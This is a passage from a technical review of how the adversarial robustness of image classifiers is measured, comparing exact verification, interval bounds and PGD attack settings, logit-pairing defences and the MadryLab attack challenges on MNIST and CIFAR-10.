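The result for each clause is 0 if all three of its terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. Another unit adds up the results for all n clauses, and its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. More ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for deciding which outputs a network can produce would therefore also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT, and with it every other problem in NP.

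Unless P = NP, no algorithm can verify the robustness of every neural network in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify or that PGD must miss errors on it. Checking an adversarial example takes one run of the network, but proving robustness may require ruling out a huge number of cases.

Those cases come from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2^300 combinations, and the network is linear within each one. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids splitting most ReLUs into their two cases. They tested it on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and a few sensor readings as input. For one input, proving that no change of up to 0.01 altered the advice took 6 seconds, while the same proof for changes of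 up to 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

### Exact verification with mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues made exact verification fast enough for whole MNIST test sets. Their method writes the network as a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. The ball and the ordinary layers are already linear. For a ReLU y = max(0, x) whose input lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, there are three cases:

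- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is always x.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is "unstable", and the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1.

The constraints for an unstable ReLU are

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a)$$

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x. A final constraint requires some wrong class to score higher than the right one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they describe an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exist, the image is robust.

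The solver avoids trying every combination of zeros and ones by letting each undecided a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. If this looser problem has no solution, the stricter one has none either, and the solver can discard the whole branch. Otherwise it fixes one of the variables and repeats the process. Tight bounds l and u help a great deal because they show that many ReLUs are stable and need no variable. For one small MNIST network, more than 95% of the images needed no branching.

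Tjeng and colleagues allowed their solver up to 1,200 seconds per image and compared its results with PGD's. They reported error rates, which the table converts to robust accuracy. A range means the solver ran out of time on some images. "Certified" training minimizes a provable bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss PGD finds.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Budget ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
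|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, PGD | 400 | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 500 | 0.1 | 88.49% | 69.19–85.64% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
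| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 6,244 | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% |

PGD overstated the robustness of every network. The error was often a fraction of a percentage point, but it grew with the perturbation budget. For the small certified MNIST design, trained separately for each budget, the error was 0.27 points at 0.1, 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. At 0.4, PGD missed adversarial examples for 976 of the 10,000 test images.

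These gaps distort the measured margins between models, though the exact results don't prove that PGD ranks any pair of networks in the table in the wrong order. At a budget of 0.3, PGD correctly ranks the large network above the small one but puts its lead at 3.00 points, when the true lead is about 1.6. At 0.1, the two small convolutional networks differ by a single image under PGD, and the exact results don't establish which is more robust.

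The missed errors are not spread evenly over the images. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each from a random start. It nearly always succeeded when the nearest example was close, and its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. This is what one would expect if distant examples have small basins of attraction. It also suggests a way to make a network look robust without being so, which is to train it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. (More restarts would probably have found some of the missed errors.)

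Under a time limit, the result of exact verification depends on the solver. For the small certified network at 0.1, the commercial solver Gurobi determined whether every image could be attacked. The free solver GLPK could only place the robust accuracy between 92.70% and 96.50%, and it found fewer errors than PGD did.

### Brackets from a proof and an attack

Ranking two models often does not require determining whether each is robust on every image. If the share of images on which model A is proved robust is higher than model B's accuracy under some attack, then A is more robust than B, and no future attack can change that.

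One MNIST network meets this standard against several rivals at a budget of 0.3. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that the network is provably robust on 93.32% of test images and withstands AutoAttack on 93.96%, which leaves 64 images undecided. None of the eight other MNIST networks tested exceeded 92.83% accuracy under the same attacks. Because that is below the first network's proven 93.32%, its first place among the nine is proved.

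PGD alone would have ranked a network by Atzmon and colleagues above the proved network. In a single 100-step run with cross-entropy and an automatic step size, the Atzmon network kept 99.10% accuracy and the proved network 95.32%, a gap of 3.78 points. Other attacks reduced the Atzmon network to 90.85%, so the proved network is actually at least 2.47 points more robust. PGD therefore certainly put the two models in the wrong order, and showing this required no adjustment of budgets or test images.

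The CIFAR-10 network described in the first section comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Verification proved it robust on 32.24% of images, and it classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. The paper's own 200-step PGD attack left it with 34.29% correct, so PGD overstated its robustness by between 1.65 and 2.05 percentage points.

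### Why proofs need small or specially trained networks

The simplest way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each pixel and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. If the correct class's logit stays above all the others throughout these ranges, the image is robust. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it treats the units in a layer as if they varied independently. If two units both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, yet interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. These overestimates accumulate over the layers.

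Training can remove most of the looseness in these bounds. Zhang and colleagues adjust the weights to reduce an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the network learns weights that make the bound tight. The benefit is specific to the verification method used in training. For an MNIST network trained with interval bounds, the same bounds proved 89.32% of the images robust at a budget of 0.3. CROWN, a linear method that usually gives much tighter bounds, proved only 34.74% robust, and an older linear method proved 2.23%. A low certified figure can therefore reflect a mismatch between the network and the verifier more than a weakness in the network.

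PGD training does not optimize a network for tight bounds. Two of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested at a budget of 0.1 have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The certified network averaged 121 unstable ReLUs per image, and the PGD-trained one averaged 546. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the certified network and 136 seconds for the PGD-trained one, and left 3% of the PGD-trained network's images undecided. Larger budgets make more ReLUs unstable, and larger networks have more ReLUs.

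Certified training greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and colleagues' network is less than half as accurate as the top model on RobustBench, which reaches 73.71%.

Verifiers have improved since then. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) combined fast attacks with a modern descendant of CROWN and compared training methods. Interval training gave 78% certified accuracy on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10, where PGD training did best, with 94%. The CIFAR-10 figure applies only to small perturbations, so it isn't comparable with leaderboard results at 8/255, but it shows that PGD-trained networks can be proved robust when the perturbation budget is small enough.

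*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers ℓ2 perturbations, which are limited by overall Euclidean distance instead of by the change to each pixel. Earlier ℓ2 methods gave tight results only for networks whose training had restricted how fast their outputs could change. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without this restriction, the new method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% when it also split the problem into cases. The paper notes that linear methods can handle millions of neurons but become less effective as the radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly. Neither paper gives a lower bound at 8/255 for the large networks that lead the CIFAR-10 table, and the evidence for their order still comes from attacks.

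## Experiments that change one attack setting at a time

When a network is too large to verify, a tester can check its measured accuracy by repeating the attack with one setting changed. If the accuracy falls, the earlier figure was too high by at least the size of the drop. If it stays the same, that setting was not limiting the attack, but changing another setting might still cause the network to misclassify more images.

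### Steps and restarts on the original networks

Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with four combinations of steps and restarts, all with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack.

| | 1 restart | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Going from one run to 20 lowered the accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 with 100. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered it by 1.4 points with one run and by 1.1 with 20. Restarts had the larger effect, but 20 runs can take 20 times as much computation as one, while 100 steps take only 2.5 times as much as 40. For each doubling of the computation, extra steps lowered the accuracy by about 1.1 points and extra restarts by about 0.6. If the step size stayed at 0.01, the longer runs could also change each pixel by up to 1.0, compared with 0.4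 for the shorter ones.

On CIFAR-10, the network kept 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack it had trained against and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same step size. Seven steps can't always cross the ball of allowed perturbations from a random start, which probably explains part of the difference.

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made the attack slightly weaker on both networks. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one run, it left 94.0% instead of 93.2%. On CIFAR-10, a 30-step attack with the margin loss left 46.8%, a point more than 20 steps with cross-entropy. (The published MNIST script computes the margin loss with the error described earlier, so the comparison may be unfair to it.)

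### The first-order conjecture

In the same paper's experiment with 100,000 random starts on each of five images per data set, the final losses clustered tightly, but the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that the loss has a great many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

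From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses information about the loss only from its gradient, would find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks.

The clustering of losses on five images is consistent with the finding that 20 restarts broke an additional 2.8% of the MNIST images compared with one restart. If the attack's success depends on the starting point for 2.8% of test images, a random sample of five has an 87% chance of containing none of them. A tight cluster of losses can also span the boundary between right and wrong answers, so that some runs succeed and others narrowly fail.

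### Logit pairing and 10,000 restarts

A harder test of the conjecture came from a family of defences that at first looked better than adversarial training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to the training loss J that pulls the logits of each image x towards those of its adversarial version x̃:

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert z(x_i)-z(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert^2$$

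Here m is the number of images in the batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 93.2% to 96.4%, measured with a single PGD run of 40 steps of size 0.01.

Kannan and colleagues also tried two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to two random unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits. They had included clean pairing as a control and were surprised that it seemed to produce robust networks.

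Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions of these models for *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They searched over the step size and the number of steps, then added restarts. Their strongest MNIST attack took 200 steps of 50/255, about 20 times the usual step size, and ran up to 10,000 times per image. In the table, "half" means half of each training batch was adversarial, and "full" means all of it was.

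| MNIST model, ε = 0.3 | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial pairing alone | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half adversarial training, with pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Half adversarial training | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Full adversarial training, with pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
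| Full adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two defences that take little compute have almost no robustness. For logit squeezing, larger and more numerous steps lowered accuracy under attack by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. Plots of the loss around test images show that a single run did so badly because training had created many local maxima. These stop a gradient search without removing the adversarial examples.

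Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images for the clean-pairing model. On some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss. They marked the value log 10, about 2.30, because an image with a higher cross-entropy loss must be misclassified. Its correct class has a probability below one tenth, so at least one of the other nine classes must be more probable.

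These results show that losses need not cluster on every network, and that one run with the usual settings can be a poor estimate of what PGD can find. Even the network with full adversarial training and no pairing scored 7.2 points lower against the strongest attack than against the weakest. The results don't contradict the conjecture as worded, because the strong attack was still PGD.

The ranking also changed. Among the five models that used adversarial training or adversarial pairing, the one that used full adversarial training with pairing fell from second place to last. The 10,000 restarts caused it to misclassify 81 more test images, compared with 47 to 54 more for each of the other four.

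These figures come from 1,000 random test images, so an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about one point. The 4.2-point gap between first and last place is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.3-point gap between full adversarial training with and without pairing is less certain, because its standard error is about 1.5 points if the two measurements are independent. The other four models are within 1.9 points of one another, and their order could easily change on another sample.

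On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Under an attack with ten steps of 2/255, logit squeezing ranked first of eight models with 27.0% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 7.0% with 400 steps of 4/255, then to 1.7% with 100 restarts, ahead of only clean pairing and an undefended network. The other five models lost between 8.4 and 11.9 points from the change in step number and size, and at most 1.7 more from the restarts. The ten-step attack can move a pixel by only 1.25 times this larger budget, so much of its weakness was probably due to how little it could move each pixel.

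### Why extra steps stop helping

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, extra steps soon stop helping the attack. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes reusing adversarial images from earlier passes through the training data, varies the number of steps against a CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 52.23% after a single run of 40 steps, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. The last 960 steps made the network misclassify about 13 more images out of 10,000.

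Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD can get stuck in a loop, where extra steps cannot produce an error. With a constant step size, PGD has no randomness after its starting point, so if a run returns to a point it has already visited, it computes the same gradient, takes the same step and repeats the loop forever.

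Such loops often form at the edge of the ball. If the nearest misclassified point lies just outside, the gradient keeps pushing the image outwards, projection keeps bringing it back, and the search ends up jumping between two points on the boundary. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, Doldo and colleagues recorded a two-point loop in which the signs of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. Since every sign is +1 or −1, about 15% of the 3,072 pixel values must have reversed direction at each step. The rest were pushed the same way each time and stayed at the limits of their ranges.

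A program that detects the loop can stop early with the same result as the full run. This saves a lot of computation on images that survive the attack, which otherwise use every step. Most images that PGD breaks need few steps, often fewer than ten, but Doldo and colleagues also found some that took thousands, so a few attacks can still succeed after the curve looks flat.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study published in August 2026, followed PGD step by step on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set. It reports that the average loss levelled off before the end of a 20-step run. It also reports that two adversarially trained networks had similar final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% at a budget of 0.2. The paper concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness.

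That conclusion goes too far, because the loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks have similar robust accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%, so their losses should be similar too. The study does show that a loss curve at one budget can't predict accuracy at another, though it covers only one data set and one small architecture.

### Changing the step size

Changing the step size can get the search out of a loop. Chiang and colleagues do this by drawing a separate step size for each pixel at each step, uniformly between zero and twice the usual value, so the average stays the same. They tested the method on the robust networks released by Mądry and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 for CIFAR-10.

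| Attack | Fixed step size | Random step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 steps | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 100 steps | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 500 steps | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, random step sizes made a short attack 1.12 points stronger, but by 100 steps the advantage was only nine images. On MNIST, the advantage was 0.84 points at 100 steps and 0.91 at 500. A 100-step run with random step sizes also beat a 500-step run with a fixed one, so randomizing the step size helped more than adding 400 steps. In a separate sweep of 40-step attacks on MNIST, random step sizes beat every fixed size at every average tested.

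The fixed step size can matter little on CIFAR-10. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports a grid of accuracies for its own network, which was trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. Each accuracy is measured after five restarts.

| | Step size 0.005 | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 steps | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
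| 60 steps | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

Accuracy varies by 0.9 points across the grid. Attacks with small steps gain the most from a longer run, presumably because they take longer to reach a high-loss part of the ball. Attacks with the largest steps do well at first and then gain almost nothing. Repeating the same attack changed the accuracy by about 0.05 points, so most of these differences are larger than the random variation between runs.

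The best settings for this network were not quite the best for an adversarially pre-trained one. On that network, the tuned attack, with 40 steps of size 0.01 and five restarts, left 57.7% accuracy, while a single 20-step run with a step size of 0.007 left 57.4%. The three main models still ranked in the same order under all three PGD settings in the paper, with gaps of at least 1.6 points between neighbours.

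Step size has a much larger effect when the steps are too small to add up to the full budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes tests on tables of cybersecurity data in which ten-step PGD was weaker than FGSM, which should not happen with sensible settings. PGD grew stronger with every increase in step size from 0.005 to 0.10, and it overtook FGSM at 0.05 or above. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.10, a third of the 0.30 budget that FGSM uses in one step. (The paper gives a different explanation, which wrongly treats ten steps of 0.01 as covering a budget of 0.30.) It recommends setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, but PGD can then change a value by the full budget only if every step moves it in the same direction.

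### Restarts on CIFAR-10

Restarts usually lower the measured accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks only slightly. With 40 steps of size 0.01, the network in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* had 62.7% accuracy after two restarts, 62.5% after four, 62.4% after eight and 62.3% after 20. In the *MemLoss* sweep, accuracy was 52.23% after one run and 51.82% after 20, a drop of 0.41 points. That drop was about three times as large as the one from increasing a single run from 40 steps to 1,000, and it took slightly less computation.

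A few restarts may also leave the ranking of models unchanged. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares standard image transformers with a variant that computes attention differently. On CIFAR-10 and other data sets, using three random starts per image made the attack more successful against both, but the variant remained more vulnerable.

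Accuracy dropped more in a much larger test, which used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network adversarially on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then briefly on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under a 20-step PGD attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack. Marius Mosbach, first author of the logit-pairing study, then ran the larger test and reduced accuracy to 52.9%.

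Restarts probably account for a good part of the 4.3-point drop from the 100-step result, because the drop is about 2.7 standard errors. Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points at this accuracy. A harder-than-average sample may explain the rest of the drop.

This result also shows how a table can become unfair when one model receives a stronger attack than its rivals. The table in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* ranks the pre-trained network, at 57.4%, above a network trained with TRADES, at 55.4%. TRADES penalizes changes in the network's predictions within the ball. Using 52.9% for the pre-trained network would have reversed the order, even though nobody had run 1,000 restarts against the TRADES network. The table keeps 57.4% and gives the lower figure in a note.

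### Changing only the loss

For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the choice of loss often matters more than any of these settings. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) tested 15 networks from RobustBench with 100 steps of size ε/4. Every run started from the original image, so the attack was not random and only the loss changed.

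They compared cross-entropy, the margin loss and a third loss called the difference of logits ratio:

$$L_{\text{ratio}} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this ratio, but it can bring the right class's probability so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

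Antoniou and colleagues also tried switching the loss during a run. The attack spends a third of its steps on cross-entropy, a third on the margin loss and a third on the ratio, and each stage starts where the last one ended. The table lists some of the networks by their RobustBench names.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Three losses in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang2020Geometry | 66.67% | 60.40% | 59.69% |
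| Gowal2021Improving | 65.79% | 65.20% | 63.84% |
| Huang2021Exploring | 64.95% | 64.15% | 63.06% |
| Dai2021Parameterizing | 63.98% | 63.23% | 61.77% |
| Carmon2019Unlabeled | 62.09% | 60.86% | 59.97% |
| Addepalli2021Towards | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.41% |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 52.24% | 52.59% | 50.27% |
| Andriushchenko2020Understanding | 47.14% | 46.62% | 44.50% |
| Zhang2019You | 46.28% | 47.44% | 45.32% |

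Zhang2020Geometry ranks first of the 15 models when the attack uses cross-entropy loss. When the attack uses the margin loss instead, the model's score drops by 6.27 points and it falls to fifth. It also ranks fifth when the attack alternates between the two losses, so its lead came from a weakness in the cross-entropy version of the attack.

The margin loss was the stronger of the two on 13 of the 15 networks, but it can also give a misleading order. It puts Engstrom2019Robustness 0.71 points ahead of Addepalli2021Towards, whereas the alternating attack puts it 1.14 points behind, the same order that cross-entropy gave. In the last two rows of the table, the alternating attack gives the same order as the margin loss instead. A tester who used only one loss would therefore have ordered at least one of these pairs differently from the stronger alternating attack.

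Alternating all three losses beat the best single loss on every network, by 0.47 to 2.12 points. Nearly all of this gain comes from combining cross-entropy with one of the other two losses. Switching between the margin loss and the ratio, which have similar formulas, changed the accuracy by at most 0.06 points on CIFAR-10. The alternating attack uses only gradients, yet it found errors that PGD with a single loss had missed in the same number of steps. This is evidence against a strong reading of the first-order conjecture.

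The attack's loss also changes the ranking in *MemLoss*, which compares TRADES with MART, a training method that puts extra weight on misclassified images. Under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, MART had the higher robust accuracy, at 52.71% against 51.72% for TRADES. Under a 40-step attack with the margin loss, TRADES had the higher accuracy, at 49.90% against 48.84%. TRADES also scored higher under AutoAttack.

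The paper treats its flat curves for steps and restarts as a sign that the attack was close to full strength and that the network was not masking its gradients. But a very similar network from the same paper had 52.97% accuracy under the five-restart attack and 50.89% under the margin loss, so the curves had levelled off about two points above the accuracy that changing the loss could reach.

### Which setting matters on which network

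Antoniou and colleagues tested three settings on the same 15 CIFAR-10 networks. Alternating between losses lowered accuracy by an average of 1.09 points compared with the best single loss. Replacing the constant step size with one that drops tenfold at two points in the run lowered it by a further 0.13, and increasing the number of runs from one to five lowered it by another 0.10. On networks like these, a tester with limited computation should vary the loss before adding restarts or going far beyond 100 steps.

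On MNIST, the same advice would miss many errors. Twenty restarts lowered the accuracy under attack of the network of Mądry and colleagues by 2.8 points, and 10,000 restarts lowered that of the five adversarially trained or adversarially paired networks of Mosbach and colleagues by between 4.7 and 8.1 points. The difference between the datasets fits the earlier finding by Gowal and colleagues that robust CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear within the ball and the robust MNIST network is not. Most starting points lead to much the same result on a nearly linear network, but on a less linear one they can lead to different peaks in the loss, only some of which are errors.

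When a network masks its gradients, an attack with the usual settings can fail almost completely. Using more and larger steps lowered the MNIST logit-squeezing network's accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 39.0% before any restarts, and changing the loss lowered Zhang2020Geometry's by more than six points. A tester doesn't know in advance whether a network masks its gradients. Trying a few very different step sizes and at least two losses, with one run each, takes far less computation than 1,000 restarts of a badly chosen attack.

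## Public challenges to attack one fixed model

A tester who varies an attack's settings tries only a few of the many searches that might lower a model's accuracy, so several groups have published a trained network and invited anyone to attack it. Mądry and colleagues did this with their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks because they expected outside attacks to measure robustness more accurately and hoped the attempts would produce new kinds of attack.

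### How the MadryLab challenges worked

The two challenges take their name from Mądry's research group at MIT. They opened in the summer of 2017 with a black-box phase, in which the organisers kept the weights and the random seed secret. Entrants therefore had to make their images on other networks, such as copies trained with the published code. The organisers also published a SHA-256 digest of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network.

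They released the MNIST weights on 19 October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights on 10 December, stopped accepting black-box entries, and opened a table of white-box attacks for each network. The MNIST challenge closed to new entries on 3 May 2022.

To enter the MNIST challenge, an entrant saved perturbed versions of all 10,000 test images as an array with 784 numbers in each row and emailed it to the organisers, Madry and colleagues. Their script checked that every pixel lay between 0 and 1 and within 0.3 of its original value, and then ran the network on the images. They sent back the network's prediction for each image and the overall accuracy. The CIFAR-10 challenge worked the same way.

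This format makes every accuracy in the tables easy to check, but it does not limit computation, so a higher-ranked attack is not necessarily more efficient. Entrants also did not have to explain their methods. wan-lab's *PCROS* (2020), the repository for the attack in second place on MNIST, announced a forthcoming paper and code in October 2020 but contains neither. The attack reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.04%, which is still a valid upper bound on that network's robust accuracy, but the repository gives no way to run the attack on another network.

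### Attacks without the weights

The best black-box entry on MNIST, AdvGAN, trains a second network to generate the perturbations and left the attacked network with 92.76% accuracy. Florian Tramèr ran PGD against three independently trained robust copies of the network, which left accuracy at 93.54%. The organisers' own PGD attack used a single robust copy and left it at 97.79%. On CIFAR-10, PGD on one robust copy left accuracy at 63.39%, and single-step attacks on an ordinarily trained copy left it at 85.23%.

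*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) later tested SignHunter, a different kind of black-box attack, on the same two networks. SignHunter can query a network with any image and use the output, but has no access to the weights or gradients. It lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 91.47%, with an average of 233 queries per successful attack, and the CIFAR-10 network's to 47.16%, with an average of 569.

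One standard white-box PGD run reduced accuracy to 92.52% on MNIST and 47.04% on CIFAR-10. SignHunter, which has no access to gradients, therefore beat that run on one network and came within 12 images of it on the other. It had a larger search budget, with about as many queries per image as there are steps in a 100-step PGD attack with 50 restarts. Even so, the single PGD run clearly missed many errors despite having full access to the weights.

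### The white-box tables

The organisers started the MNIST table with their own attacks. FGSM reduced the network's accuracy to 96.36%, one run of 100-step PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 92.52%, and 50 restarts of the same PGD attack reduced it to 89.62%. Guided Local Attack, which Siyuan Yi submitted in August 2021, was the last leader and reduced it to 88.00%. Accuracy under the single PGD run was therefore at least 4.52 points higher than the network's robust accuracy, and restarts alone account for 2.90 of those points.

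The other 1.62 points took nearly four years and twelve entries. Samarth Gupta gained almost half of this in May 2018, with an attack that chose a wrong class for each image and raised its logit relative to the right one. That left 88.85%, and the eleven later entries together broke only 85 more images. (The table dates one of them, at 88.06%, to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist. The year was probably 2020, because weaker attacks took first place between those dates.)

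On CIFAR-10, one run of 20-step PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 47.04%, ten restarts reduced it to 45.21%, and the strongest attack as of February 2020 reduced it to 43.99%. Restarts account for 1.83 of the 3.05 percentage points between the single run and the strongest attack.

Tianhang Zheng submitted the ten-restart PGD attack in August 2018, three days after entering a new attack that cut the model's accuracy to 44.71%. That was 2.33 points lower than the organisers' single PGD run, but only 0.50 points lower than PGD with ten restarts. Without the ten-restart entry, readers could easily have credited the new method with an improvement that came mostly from running an attack more than once.

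### How the leading attacks search

Zheng's new attack was the one that Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, proposed. PGD perturbs each test image separately. This attack perturbs a batch of 100 to 200 images together, and the step for each image depends on the others. For image i in a batch of M images, the stronger of its two versions replaces the PGD step with

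$$x_i \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\Big\{x_i + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla L(x_i) + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[K(x_i,x_j)\,\nabla L(x_j) + \nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big)\Big\}$$

$$K(x_i,x_j) = e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/h}$$

The function K is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term in the sum adds the gradients of similar images, and the second pushes the images apart. If c is 0, only the ordinary gradient remains. If the batch holds a single image, the formula multiplies its gradient by 1 + c, which doesn't change any signs. In both cases the attack is the same as PGD.

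Zheng and colleagues derived this rule by looking for a distribution of adversarial images that has a high average loss and lies far from the original data. But robust accuracy depends on each image's ball separately, so the other images in the batch can affect where in the ball the search goes but not whether the ball contains an error.

On MNIST, with 200 steps and 50 restarts each, the new attack lowered the model's accuracy to 88.79%, compared with 89.49% for PGD. PGD scattered its changes over the whole picture, while the new attack concentrated them around the digit. On CIFAR-10, a single 100-step run of the new attack lowered accuracy to 44.98%, compared with 45.09% for PGD, a difference of 11 images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the test images are too complex and too sparse to represent the distribution they came from.

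The interval attack, which led the MNIST table in early 2019, replaces the gradient with a slope that describes a small region. A gradient describes the loss at only one point, and following it can lead to a poor peak nearby. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, obtained the slope with a verification method that finds two parallel linear functions, one below the network's output throughout the region and one above it. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and the output lies between 2x and 2x + 3, the slope is 2.

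At each step, the attack widens the region around the current image until the bounds no longer rule out an error, or until the region reaches half the budget. It then moves the image along the slope. After a fixed number of steps, it runs ordinary PGD from the resulting image. A very small region gives little more information than the ordinary gradient, and a large one makes the bounds so loose that the slope can point the wrong way.

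Wang and colleagues ran both attacks from the same 100,000 random starting points on each of two MNIST images. PGD failed every time, and the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the starts. With 95% confidence, PGD's chance of success from a random start was below about 1 in 33,000, so no practical number of restarts would have broken these images. Wang and colleagues had picked the two images from those that the interval attack had broken and PGD had not, so they were not typical.

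The final PGD losses on both images clustered tightly, as Mądry and colleagues had observed on their own images, although much higher losses existed in the same ball. A tight cluster is therefore weak evidence that PGD has found the maximum. Wang and colleagues also argue that the result refutes the first-order conjecture. That is debatable, because their attack computes bounds from the network's weights and does not rely on gradients alone.

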